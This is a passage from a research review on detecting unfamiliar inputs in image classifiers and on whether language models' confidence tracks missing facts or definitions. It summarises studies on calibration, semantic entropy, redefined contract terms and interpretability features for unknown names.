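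More elaborate detectors followed, but Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that plain improvements to the classifier worked about as well. On the standard small benchmarks, a network's accuracy on known categories correlated at 0.95 with its AUROC for detecting unknown ones. On a benchmark with 20 known categories and 180 unknown ones, the simplest method's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.83 with longer training, more varied training pictures and the highest logit as the score instead of the highest softmax probability. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which tends to be lower for new kinds of thing. For example, it gives logits of 10 and 5 the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 0.

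The correlation was weaker among varied networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It was 0.88 when the new categories resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't. New categories that resembled the known ones were harder to detect. With bird species, the AUROC was 0.79 for the more similar new species and 0.88 for the less similar ones.

The ImageNet figures call for some caution. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) cites a later finding that the "unknown" pictures in this test overlapped with the known categories by more than 40%. A network would have lost marks for correctly recognising one of the overlapping pictures.

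### Detecting that something familiar is missing

Why should a new kind of object produce low logits? Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that these detectors respond to the absence of familiar features and not to the presence of new ones. Just before its logits, a network computes a list of features, numbers that mostly rise when some learned pattern appears in the picture. If feature j has value z_j and category k gives it weight w_kj, then

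logit of k = sum over j of w_kj · z_j.

A new kind of object contains fewer of the learned patterns, so fewer features are high and even the best logit is low.

In a network trained on six kinds of object, pictures of those kinds raised about ten features above a chosen level, while pictures of four new kinds raised about six. To find out which features mattered, Dietterich and Guyer trained another network and blurred the main object in each picture but left the background sharp, so any feature that changed must have depended on the object. Across 857 pictures of new kinds, weak responses from features that normally signal a familiar object explained nearly all the differences in how novel the pictures scored. In the picture that scored as most novel, these features lowered the top logit by 6.2, and all the others together lowered it by 1.3.

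The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a familiar object will make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC for separating them from new ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54. A low score can therefore mean either a new kind of thing or a familiar thing seen badly.

Another prediction was that training on more categories would help. Adding 80 categories to a network's original ten raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89. This is weaker support, because a network that detected new features would also benefit from learning more patterns. But even after the extra training, pictures of new kinds activated fewer features than pictures of known kinds.

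If the hypothesis is right, a detector should miss a new object that appears beside a familiar one, because the familiar object keeps the top logit high. Dietterich and Guyer argue for this but do not test it. The same should happen when a single new object has many familiar features. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) calls networks' tendency to confidently mistake such objects for known kinds the "familiarity trap". Kelvin had a similar problem with the Sun, which had everything his explanation needed because it was a large, hot body held together by gravity.

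### Unsure of the label, or looking at something new?

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors don't measure whether a picture shows a new kind of thing. A score based on probabilities measures whether the network is unsure which known label fits, while a score based on features measures whether the picture's features are far from those of the training pictures.

Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known categories, so a network has good reason to be unsure of the label. When Li and colleagues tested how well these photographs could be distinguished from pictures of unknown categories, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Conversely, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks.

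Large networks made such errors too. Li and colleagues tested 14 of them on three collections of unknown pictures, setting each threshold so that the network accepted 95% of known pictures. At those thresholds, the networks also accepted an average of 66.5% of the unknown pictures.

A similar result held for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It accepted at least 95% of examples drawn from image captions, a source absent from its training. But the same three labels apply to sentences from captions, so the test changed the source of the examples without requiring a new concept.

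The airplane, cat and truck classifier is a clearer case. It was 95% accurate on its three categories. Li and colleagues showed it dogs and scored each picture by its Mahalanobis distance, which is how far the picture's features are from a category's average, adjusted for how much each feature usually varies. The AUROC for detecting dogs was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the two animals overlapped almost entirely in a plot of the network's features.

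The pixels showed the difference between cats and dogs, and the network could have learned it by training on dogs. But for a detector limited to the trained network's features, that difference was close to unrepresentable, which is a case of feature collapse. The collapse was probably not complete, since one score's failure doesn't show that the features contain no usable difference.

To estimate how much difference remains between the features of known and unknown pictures, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that learns from both. No real detector could be trained this way, because nobody has examples of the unknown kinds in advance. They treat the oracle's error on new pictures as the lowest error any feature-based method could achieve. Even for the largest network they tested, this error was over 5% on a difficult collection of unknown categories.

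The 5% floor is an estimate because it depends on the choice of oracle. This oracle is linear, so it can divide the features only with a flat boundary. If the known pictures formed a ring around the unknown ones, a flat boundary would separate them badly, but distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. The argument that identical features must give identical scores is still exact.

A second comparison doesn't have this problem. Li and colleagues used the unknown pictures to choose which directions in the features the Mahalanobis distance should use, which raised its AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. So the features often did separate unknown pictures from known ones, but a detector built without examples of the new kind had no way to identify the directions that separated them. Directions chosen for one collection of unknown pictures also made detection worse on others.

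### Ensembles, added outliers and density

One possible remedy is to use disagreement among several models. Li and colleagues object that the models would all agree if they had unlimited training data on the known categories, even though new kinds would still exist. They tested a related method that keeps a range of possible settings for the network's last layer, and its detection got worse as the training data grew. That method is not a deep ensemble, whose separately trained networks may learn different features. Dietterich and Guyer think ensembles would need that variety to improve detection much.

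Another remedy, outlier exposure, also trains the network on pictures of other things, teaching it to be uncertain about them. In Li and colleagues' tests, this improved detection of most new kinds but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of known kinds, which a useful classifier should still recognise.

A developer could instead add an "unknown" category. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. The network then recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unknown, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. It had learned "unknown" as another known category, made up of things like cups and skyscrapers.

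A program could also learn how common each possible picture is, as the seed program's density test does for lengths. But even a perfect estimate of density may not give the best detector. Suppose the lengths of known seeds follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and those of a new kind follow the same curve shifted 2 millimetres higher. A density test treats unusually short and unusually long seeds as equally suspicious, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Treating longer seeds as more suspicious gives 0.92, but somebody would have to know that the new seeds are longer to choose that rule.

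### When detection is possible in principle

These failures might only show that current methods are poor. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, 2022) and a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), examine what any method could achieve after training only on known kinds. They call detection learnable if a single method's error gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error as the training data grows. The same method must do this for every combination of known and new kinds that the assumptions allow.

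Detection is not learnable without assumptions. Suppose new seeds have the same lengths as known ones and make up a share α of the seeds in use. Accepting every seed misclassifies only the new ones, for an error rate of α, and rejecting every seed misclassifies only the known ones, for an error rate of 1 − α. No rule can do better than the lower of these two rates. The program should therefore accept everything if new seeds are rare and reject everything if they are common, but training data without any new seeds can't show how common they are. A detector has the same problem when new kinds differ from known ones only in a factor it can't represent.

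Classifiers can fail to detect new kinds even if these never overlap with the known ones. Fang and colleagues prove that, without overlap, a standard type of neural network can learn to detect new kinds only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

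Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach more hopeful results in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* by adding assumptions. They also distinguish a weaker kind of success, where a method always succeeds given enough examples but the number it needs depends on the case, from a stronger kind, where one number of examples is enough for every case.

| Assumption | Succeeds eventually? | One number of examples enough? |
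|---|---|---|
| Known and new kinds don't overlap | no | no |
| A gap of at least a stated size separates them | yes | yes, if the known kinds occupy a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and the density of either group changes smoothly | yes | yes, on the same condition |
| No overlap, and the known kinds have a continuous density over a region without holes or dents | yes | no |

The seed program shows how a gap between known and new kinds helps. Suppose the lengths of known seeds span less than 10 millimetres, and every new kind differs from them by more than half a millimetre. If the program accepts only lengths within half a millimetre of a recorded seed, it will never accept a new kind. It may still wrongly reject some known seeds. But the range can be divided into 20 intervals of half a millimetre, and one recorded seed in an interval is enough for the program to accept every length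 in it. After 1,000 recorded seeds, it will therefore reject fewer than 1% of known ones on average.

The gap must exist in whatever the detector measures, and the three-category network's features had little or no gap between cats and dogs. Pictures also have thousands of dimensions instead of one, so covering the known region could take an impossible number of examples. Given the theorems, it is therefore important to find a small set of features that separate new kinds from old ones.

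### Using features that the classifier ignores

Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that networks already compute some such features but discard them at the last step. When a category gives a feature a weight near zero, even an unusual value barely affects that category's logit. Their method, COSTARR, compares both the original features and the weighted ones with the averages for the chosen category. If "cosine" measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, then

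COSTARR score = (highest logit, rescaled to between 0 and 1) · ½ · (1 + cosine).

Suppose a network trained on trucks and birds measures wheels and wings. A typical truck has 5 for wheels and 0 for wings, and the truck logit uses only wheels. An airplane has 5 for wheels and 4 for wings, so it gets the same truck logit. But the wings lower the second part of the COSTARR score, ½ · (1 + cosine), from 1 to 0.94. Unlike the highest logit, the method can therefore respond to an unexpected feature even when all the familiar ones are present.

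On pictures chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet's categories, COSTARR made the right decision 78.8% of the time with one modern network, compared with 75.8% for the best earlier method and 72.3% for the highest logit. With another network, COSTARR beat the best earlier method by only 0.1 percentage points. On a related measure, the original features alone scored 0.809 with the first network and the full method scored 0.812, so the evidence for combining both sets of features is weaker than the evidence for using the ignored ones.

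COSTARR can use only features that the network has learned. Dietterich and Guyer suggest a more general approach of training a detector for anything interesting in a picture, then flagging regions that activate few known features. That might catch a new object beside a familiar one, but they left the idea for future research.

### Broad pretraining and vision-language models

Training a network on a wide range of pictures before teaching it a specific task can give it features that a narrow classifier lacks. A network that has already learned to separate breeds of dog is unlikely to confuse dogs with cats just because its current task has no dog category. Li and colleagues agree that this helps. At the threshold that accepts 95% of pictures of known kinds, a standard ImageNet network also accepted 77% of the pictures in one difficult collection of unknown kinds, while a very large network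 first trained on internet-scale data accepted 56%.

Vision-language models learn from pictures and text together. With CLIP, an early example, the user supplies category names as text and the model finds the one that best matches a picture. If the names are "airplane", "cat" and "truck", it must still give a picture of a dog one of those names. Adding "dog" to the list can solve the problem without retraining, provided that the model has already learned about dogs. In that case, the model had the concept and only the name was missing from the user's list, which is closer to missing information than to lacking a concept.

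In the same test, a large network pretrained with CLIP's method accepted 69% of the unknown pictures. This is only indirect evidence about vision-language models, because the test used the network's probabilities for ImageNet's fixed categories. A model that answers in its own words doesn't have to choose from a list. It might describe an unfamiliar animal by its parts, the way someone who had never seen a platypus could mention its fur and duck-like bill. That would be a way to construct a concept, but the model could also name the nearest familiar animal.

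Broad pretraining helps partly by adding to the list of known kinds. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that detection improved sharply when the pretraining had included the supposedly unknown categories, although accuracy on the known ones hardly changed. Vaze and colleagues noticed the same advantage in one of their networks. To test whether a vision-language model can detect a kind that is new to it, researchers would need pictures of something absent from its pretraining, and none of these experiments tested a vision-language model that way.

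## Does a language model's confidence fall when it lacks what the answer depends on?

A language model can express uncertainty in more ways than an image classifier can. It can state its confidence in words, spread probability over several answers, or answer differently when asked the same question again. Researchers have used all of these signals to predict which answers are wrong, often successfully. When the model lacks what the answer depends on, the signals tend to show uncertainty if several answers look plausible, but mostly don't if one familiar answer still fits.

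### Early tests of self-knowledge

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They also had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was correct, which they called P(True). For another measure, P(IK), short for "I know", they trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly.

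P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, was lower when the prompt contained only the question than when it also included a relevant document or a hint towards solving a maths problem. The model showed this difference although it had been trained only on questions without such material.

P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, carried over less well to new tasks. A model trained on trivia could partly predict which arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions it would get right, but its probabilities there were poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues also worried that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for anyone rather than what a particular model knows. They compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which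 is limited evidence of self-knowledge.

### Asking the same question ten times

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used a method that needs no training. They asked a model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its replies, and grouped the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implied the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' probabilities.

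One of their questions was what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is a protein variant called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12D. If six of ten answers were G12C and four were G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0.97 bits. If all ten were G12C in different wordings, it would be zero.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. A trained predictor inspired by Kadavath and colleagues' work reached 0.69 and did worse when its training questions came from a different collection from the test questions.

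But if all ten answers were G12D, the semantic entropy would also be zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect errors that change with irrelevant details, such as the random seed, and acknowledged that it isn't suited to errors a model makes consistently.

Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues that measured this weakness. They drew fifteen answers per question and looked for cases where all fifteen were wrong in the same way. For these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46, compared with 0.88 for errors that varied. An AUROC no higher than 0.5 is expected if the same answers are used both to identify these errors and to calculate entropy, because an error that never varies has zero entropy, which can't be higher than the entropy of a right answer.

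Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this makes their errors more alike. Althoubi tested two sizes of a model called Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else. If n answers to a question are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

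If six of eight wrong answers are "12" and the other two are "15", C is 32/56, or 57%. On one set of maths problems, reasoning raised the smaller model's average from 38% to 51%. The average rose for both model sizes on all five sets of questions.

Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%, so a user would usually still want reasoning switched on. But the remaining errors are harder to detect by asking the same question again. Reasoning also reversed another signal in the smaller model. Answers to which it gave a higher probability were more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

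Both experiments used questions that have known answers and mostly call for facts or calculation. At most, they tested the effect of missing information rather than missing concepts, and some of the errors were probably mistakes in reasoning by models that lacked nothing the answer depended on.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Training may reveal an error that a model makes consistently, even if comparing its repeated answers can't. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy, then examined what the models had learned.

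They had the models answer multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic without any written reasoning. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to each option and called the probability on the right option the model's accuracy on that question. They then trained a copy of the model to predict this accuracy before answering, using a simple formula that turned its internal state into a single score. They kept whole topics out of the training set. For example, the medical test questions covered the eyes, the skin and physiology, and the training questions covered 18 other categories.

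Before training, Yax and colleagues asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. On average, these percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, which is close to zero. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of that gain could come from the change in method, because the second measure of confidence was a score read from inside the model instead of a stated percentage.

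The trained score could have been following either of two things. One is accuracy. The other is output consistency, meaning how concentrated a model's answers are on one option, whether or not that option is right:

output consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M,

where H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options and M is the number of options. The formula never refers to the right answer. The table shows three possible cases with four options.

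| Probabilities for A, B, C and D | Output consistency | Accuracy if A is right | Accuracy if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.88 | 97% | 1% |

In the last row, a score that follows consistency is high whichever option is right. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence behaved this way, with a correlation of 0.94 with output consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model's confidence was accurate when it firmly chose the right option, but often far too high when it firmly chose a wrong one.

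The model also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its real accuracy was lower than that on many questions. To predict less than 25%, it would have needed some evidence that its favourite option was wrong. A signal based on consistency provides no such evidence, so the lowest sensible prediction it can support is 25%, when the options are tied.

Arithmetic was an exception, where the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test questions were easy multiplications, and the training set included easy additions and subtractions as well as harder multiplications. Yax and colleagues suspected that the model had learned how well it did on closely related questions. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and other subjects, confidence followed consistency again. Across all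 the subjects, the further a test question was from the training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

The order of learning fits this explanation. The trained score reflected consistency early on and accuracy later. On the academic and medical questions, it reflected accuracy only for questions the model had trained on.

The score might simply copy the output probabilities, since Yax and colleagues read it from the end of the network, where those probabilities are nearly complete. They repeated the experiment with a score read from the middle. Its correlation with accuracy was lower, averaging 0.55, and it largely stopped following accuracy on arithmetic, but confidence still followed consistency.

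A model that is good at a subject is usually right when it is consistent, so the trained confidence is still useful for ordinary doubt. It is weak at flagging wrong answers that the model gives consistently. Training text contains false beliefs as well as true ones, and a model may repeat both with equal consistency. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people's confidence in what they had seen similarly matched their consistency better than their accuracy. Kelvin made much the same mistake when he grew more certain about the Sun's age.

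The models were small, and every question included the right answer among its options. The experiment therefore tested missing information, meaning facts a model had not learned or had learned wrongly.

### A contract that redefines "Trademarks"

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, came closer to the case of a missing concept by withholding definitions. Contracts, manuals and online communities often give a familiar word a special meaning and explain it in only one place. Someone who hasn't read that explanation may not realise the word is being used differently.

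In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer about unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Suppose the distributor notices another company using a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. Must the distributor report it?

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra got this wrong when given the reporting clause without the definition. In ordinary English, a confusingly similar name sounds like something a trademark owner would want reported. When given the definition, the model answered that the duty covers only the listed names, which Wu and Xiao count as correct.

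They argue that the clause alone gives no sign of the narrow meaning. That seems slightly too strong, because "Trademarks" is capitalised, and lawyers know that contracts capitalise the terms they define. A careful reader could say that the answer depends on the contract's definition. But most contracts capitalise many terms, and the special meaning makes no difference to most questions, so a reader who relied on capitals alone would attach a warning to almost every answer.

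A model can easily lack information the answer depends on, because many systems search a long document and show the model only a few passages. In Wu and Xiao's tests of such systems on contracts, the passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

### Why familiar words did more harm than strange ones

Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group to compare three kinds of terms: common words with new meanings, made-up words, and ordinary words used in their usual sense. Each question had four options. The table shows how often two models were wrong without the definitions, and how well two warning signals separated DeepSeek V4 Flash's wrong answers from its right ones.

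| Kind of word | Errors, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Errors, GPT-6-astra | AUROC of disagreement among ten answers | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Rarity does not explain the errors, because the invented words did not cause the most. An invented word has no usual meaning, so a model has to infer one from the surrounding text. This evidently worked fairly well, since the error rate was below the 75% expected from random guessing among four options. A common word already has a meaning, and a wrong option may fit that meaning perfectly, in which case nothing prompts the model to use another.

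This also explains why the warnings were weakest for redefined words. When a wrong option fits well, the model can choose it as firmly as it would a right one. The AUROC of stated confidence on these words was slightly below 0.5, but the margin of error includes 0.5, so the safest reading is that stated confidence carried no information. Stated confidence was somewhat useful for invented words.

Repeating the questions gave similar results. In a larger set of 761 questions, DeepSeek's first answer was wrong on 229. On 93 of these, all ten further answers repeated the same error. Taking a majority vote left 65% of the errors on redefined words uncorrected, compared with 58% for invented words and 43% for words in their usual sense. On another 61 of the 229 questions, however, all ten further answers were right, so not every error was a consistent misreading.

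Asking a second model wouldn't have helped much either. DeepSeek made 78% of the errors that GPT-6-astra made, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. Models that have learned the same usual meanings can be misled by the same words.

The comparison exaggerates the harm redefined words usually do, because Wu and Xiao chose new meanings that conflicted with the old ones and wrote questions to test the consequences. A redefinition closer to the usual meaning would presumably do less harm.

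### Where the definition has to come from

DeepSeek answered 70% of the 761 questions correctly without a definition and 97% with the source's definition. Wu and Xiao also had the model write its own definition of each term, given the general subject but not the source. With those definitions, it answered 71% correctly.

The model's own definitions fixed 86 errors but turned 79 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of only 7. The source's definitions fixed 209 errors and spoiled only 6 right answers. A model that writes a definition from memory will tend to give the usual meaning, which is what misled it in the first place.

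Part of the improvement could have come from matching words in the definition to words in the right option. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions where a check for shared words singled out no option. Accuracy on these was 62% without a definition, 91% with the source's definition and 54% with the model's own definition, so word matching doesn't explain the result.

Another model, Jev, is built to report its confidence along with its answers. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better when it had the right meaning. On the questions with invented vocabularies, the AUROC was 0.64 without a definition and 0.82 with a short explanation based on the source. On a set of contract questions, it rose from 0.64 to 0.87. However, the explanations also removed most of Jev's errors, and the few that remained may have been easier to detect.

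The two GPT models can nearly always use a definition they receive. On 1,244 human-written questions from an earlier project, each stating a new meaning for a word, GPT-5.6-terra followed the stated meaning 95.0% of the time and GPT-6-astra 99.8%. A newer version of DeepSeek's model did so only 63.0% of the time, so its errors don't always come from a missing definition.

These experiments tested missing information or, at most, concepts the model could construct. In the contract, the model already understood names, lists and duties to report, and lacked only one fact about how the document used a word. Some of the invented terms may have been closer to new concepts, but they were still far from wholly unfamiliar ideas. The model could represent every missing factor, since a sentence or two in the prompt could change its answer.

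### How far to trust the answer keys

The main weakness of Wu and Xiao's study is that language models drafted the questions and most of the answer keys. Two other models checked 20 questions from each source against the documents. Both supported the stored answer on 18 of the questions with invented vocabularies and 13 of the contract questions, but on only 3 of the questions about the jargon of Reddit communities and 5 of those about a cryptocurrency exchange. Wu and Xiao treat the last two sets as exploratory.

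One of them then answered 27 of these questions without seeing the keys. After checking the sources again, they judged that 10 keys were sound, 14 questions were defective and 3 were borderline. They had picked 17 of the 27 for review because the checking models disagreed, so this result doesn't mean that half of all the questions are bad. Removing the 14 defective questions hardly changed how well they could rank the models' errors, and the count of repeated errors stayed at 93. But most of the keys have had no human review.

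Even the "Trademarks" answer is open to argument. A confusingly similar name can infringe a registered one, so a lawyer might call using it an unauthorised use of a name on the list. The example still shows that the definition changed the model's answer, but less clearly that it corrected a wrong one.

The results for contracts were also more mixed overall. In a sample of 1,500 contract questions, adding the definition fixed 163 of GPT-5.6-terra's 320 errors but introduced 83 new ones. Some answers depended on other parts of the contract, and at least one depended on a redacted exhibit. On a separate set of 671 questions built around definitions, adding the definition in its original wording raised accuracy from 77% to 98%. A definition helps most when the answer depends on it, and nobody has measured how often that is the case for real users' questions.

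The table's AUROCs measure how well a signal separates wrong answers from right ones when the definition is absent. They don't show whether confidence falls because the definition is absent, which would require comparing confidence on the same question with and without it. The models also had to choose one of the four options, and Wu and Xiao did not test what happens when a model can decline, search the document or ask what a word means.

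### Evidence that confidence does useful work

Other results from 2026 are more encouraging. Kumaran and colleagues showed that low confidence leads models to decline questions, and the effect was large. Gemma 3 27B declined 66.5% of questions when the researchers altered its internal state to lower its confidence, and 7.0% when they raised its confidence. On a separate set of factual questions used for calibration, GPT-4o's output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90.

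That is strong evidence that confidence affects what a model does. The effect on accuracy was smaller. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it declined more than half and was right on 69.1% of the rest. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% as the share it answered rose from about a third to 93%. The models declined many questions they could have got right.

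These findings are compatible with Wu and Xiao's. Kumaran and colleagues asked about obscure facts, such as who won a particular award in 2010. Several answers to such questions can look equally likely, as with obscure dates, whereas the ordinary meaning of "Trademarks" gives a model one answer that fits well.

Different measures of confidence also measure different things. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and state their confidence, then later choose between giving that answer to an imaginary user and replying "I don't know". In four models that answered without written reasoning, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC typically about 0.13 higher. Output probabilities usually predicted the two about equally well.

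This gap could arise even if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of being right. If a model declines whenever its stated confidence is below some level, that confidence will predict declining very well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with the output probabilities. The remainder still predicted declining but barely predicted correctness. Four reasoning models showed a similar gap. A chatbot's stated confidence of 90% may therefore mostly reflect how likely it is to stick with its answer rather than decline.

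*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that combining stated confidence with agreement between just two answers worked better than using either signal alone with many more answers. This improvement takes little compute and is useful for ordinary doubt, but it is less promising for redefined words, where Wu and Xiao found that both signals were weak.

### When the right answer isn't on the list

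Some researchers have tested whether a model's confidence falls when the right answer is removed from a list of options. In Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, models became less accurate and less well calibrated when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. They were worse at judging that the right answer was missing from the list than at choosing from it, much like the students and mechanics who were given the shortened fault diagrams.

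Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested five models, the most capable of which was GPT-5, on 500 medical exam questions. In one test, they added warnings such as "Some clinical details may be incomplete." In another, they replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They conclude that confidence changes little when clinical information is missing, although the models varied widely in how often they chose the new option.

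Neither test quite supports that conclusion. The warnings removed nothing from the questions, so a model that could still work out the answer should not have become less confident. GPT-5 was right 82% to 84% of the time with or without the warnings, and its stated confidence was slightly below its accuracy, which is close to ideal.

The second test also kept the patient's details and removed only the right option. A model that could make the diagnosis could also detect that it was missing from the list, but "insufficient information" would misdescribe the problem. This is like a vision model whose user forgot to include "dog" among the possible names. High confidence in one of the wrong options is still a bad sign, because it shows that the model failed to reject a list with no right answer. But it doesn't show how the model would behave if it lacked the medical concept itself.

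## How do language models react to ideas absent from their training?

The exam questions with the right option removed were still about diseases that had probably appeared in the models' training data. To test how a model behaves without a concept, researchers need an idea that they can be fairly sure was absent from that data. Most have used the names of imaginary athletes, made-up diseases or, for models trained only on old text, modern inventions. An unfamiliar name often leaves a clear trace in a model's internal state. Whether the trace affects the answer depends on later training, and the link between the two is often weak.

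### A signal for unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this trace in small open models, mainly from Google's Gemma 2 family. They had the models fill in facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They called an item known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded everything in between. To examine the internal state they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature they calculated

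separation = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active).

Some features were active almost only on unknown names, and others almost only on known names, regardless of the type of item named. For example, the title "12 Angry Men" activated a known-name feature, while "20 Angry Men" activated an unknown-name feature.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features directly. Strongly increasing the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the smaller Gemma model decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items. Increasing the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had declined to discuss without the change.

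These features were already present in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. Gemma's developers later trained it to decline to answer, and this training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

### When a familiar name misleads

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote a "can't answer" reply appeared to be active by default when a user asked something, and features for familiar names and topics suppressed them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball" because the familiar name suppressed the default. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin did not suppress it, and the model replied that it had no record of him. When the researchers activated the familiarity features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

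This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When the researchers asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the familiarity features, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough.

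If a model recognizes a person's name, that is a reason to expect it to know some facts about them, but not necessarily the one in the question. Ferrando and colleagues' definition leaves room for the mistake of assuming it does, because it counts a player as known if the model gets two facts about them right. The same mistake is possible with a subject as familiar as the Sun.

### How much does the signal affect the answer?

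Ferrando and colleagues' additions were about twice as large as the internal state they were added to. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, asked whether the same features matter at the levels they reach on ordinary questions. They paired each question about an unknown item with a similar question about a known one, then copied the feature's value from the unknown item's question into the known item's. They measured the result as

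share transferred = (rise in declining after copying) / (natural difference in declining between the two questions).

Suppose a model declines 60% of questions about unknown items and 10% of those about known ones. If copying a feature raises the 10% to 15%, it transfers 5 points of the 50-point gap, or 10%. Che and Li found that both published features transferred only a small share. The unknown-name feature made the model decline more only when they pushed it beyond its natural range. A separate feature for refusing instructions had an effect at natural levels, so the method could detect such effects.

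Familiarity may still matter in a form that no single feature captures. Che and Li also tested the average difference between the internal states for unknown and known names. In a Llama model, adding this difference strongly affected whether it declined to answer, but removing the difference had only a weak effect. Several parts of the model may carry the same information, so removing one copy would leave the others. In Gemma, removing the difference had a stronger effect than adding it.

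Anthropic's researchers had encountered a similar problem. Their interventions had to be much stronger than natural levels to have interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. "Familiarity switches off a default refusal" is a useful summary, but it probably describes only part of the mechanism.

A model can also have an accurate internal signal of whether something is familiar and hardly use it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examined Bielik, a family of Polish language models. In a version with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), the signal was already close to its maximum accuracy. But even the 11-billion-parameter version almost never declined to answer, and the models wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes.

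The signal's scores were similar for invented athletes and real but obscure ones, so they can't show whether a person exists. This may not matter much for deciding when to decline to answer, because the model lacks the facts either way.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people. One group of models often answered "unknown", while the other never did and always produced a confident-looking biography.

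All of this evidence is about missing information, because the models had the concepts of an athlete, a film and a song but lacked facts about particular ones.

### Made-up terms

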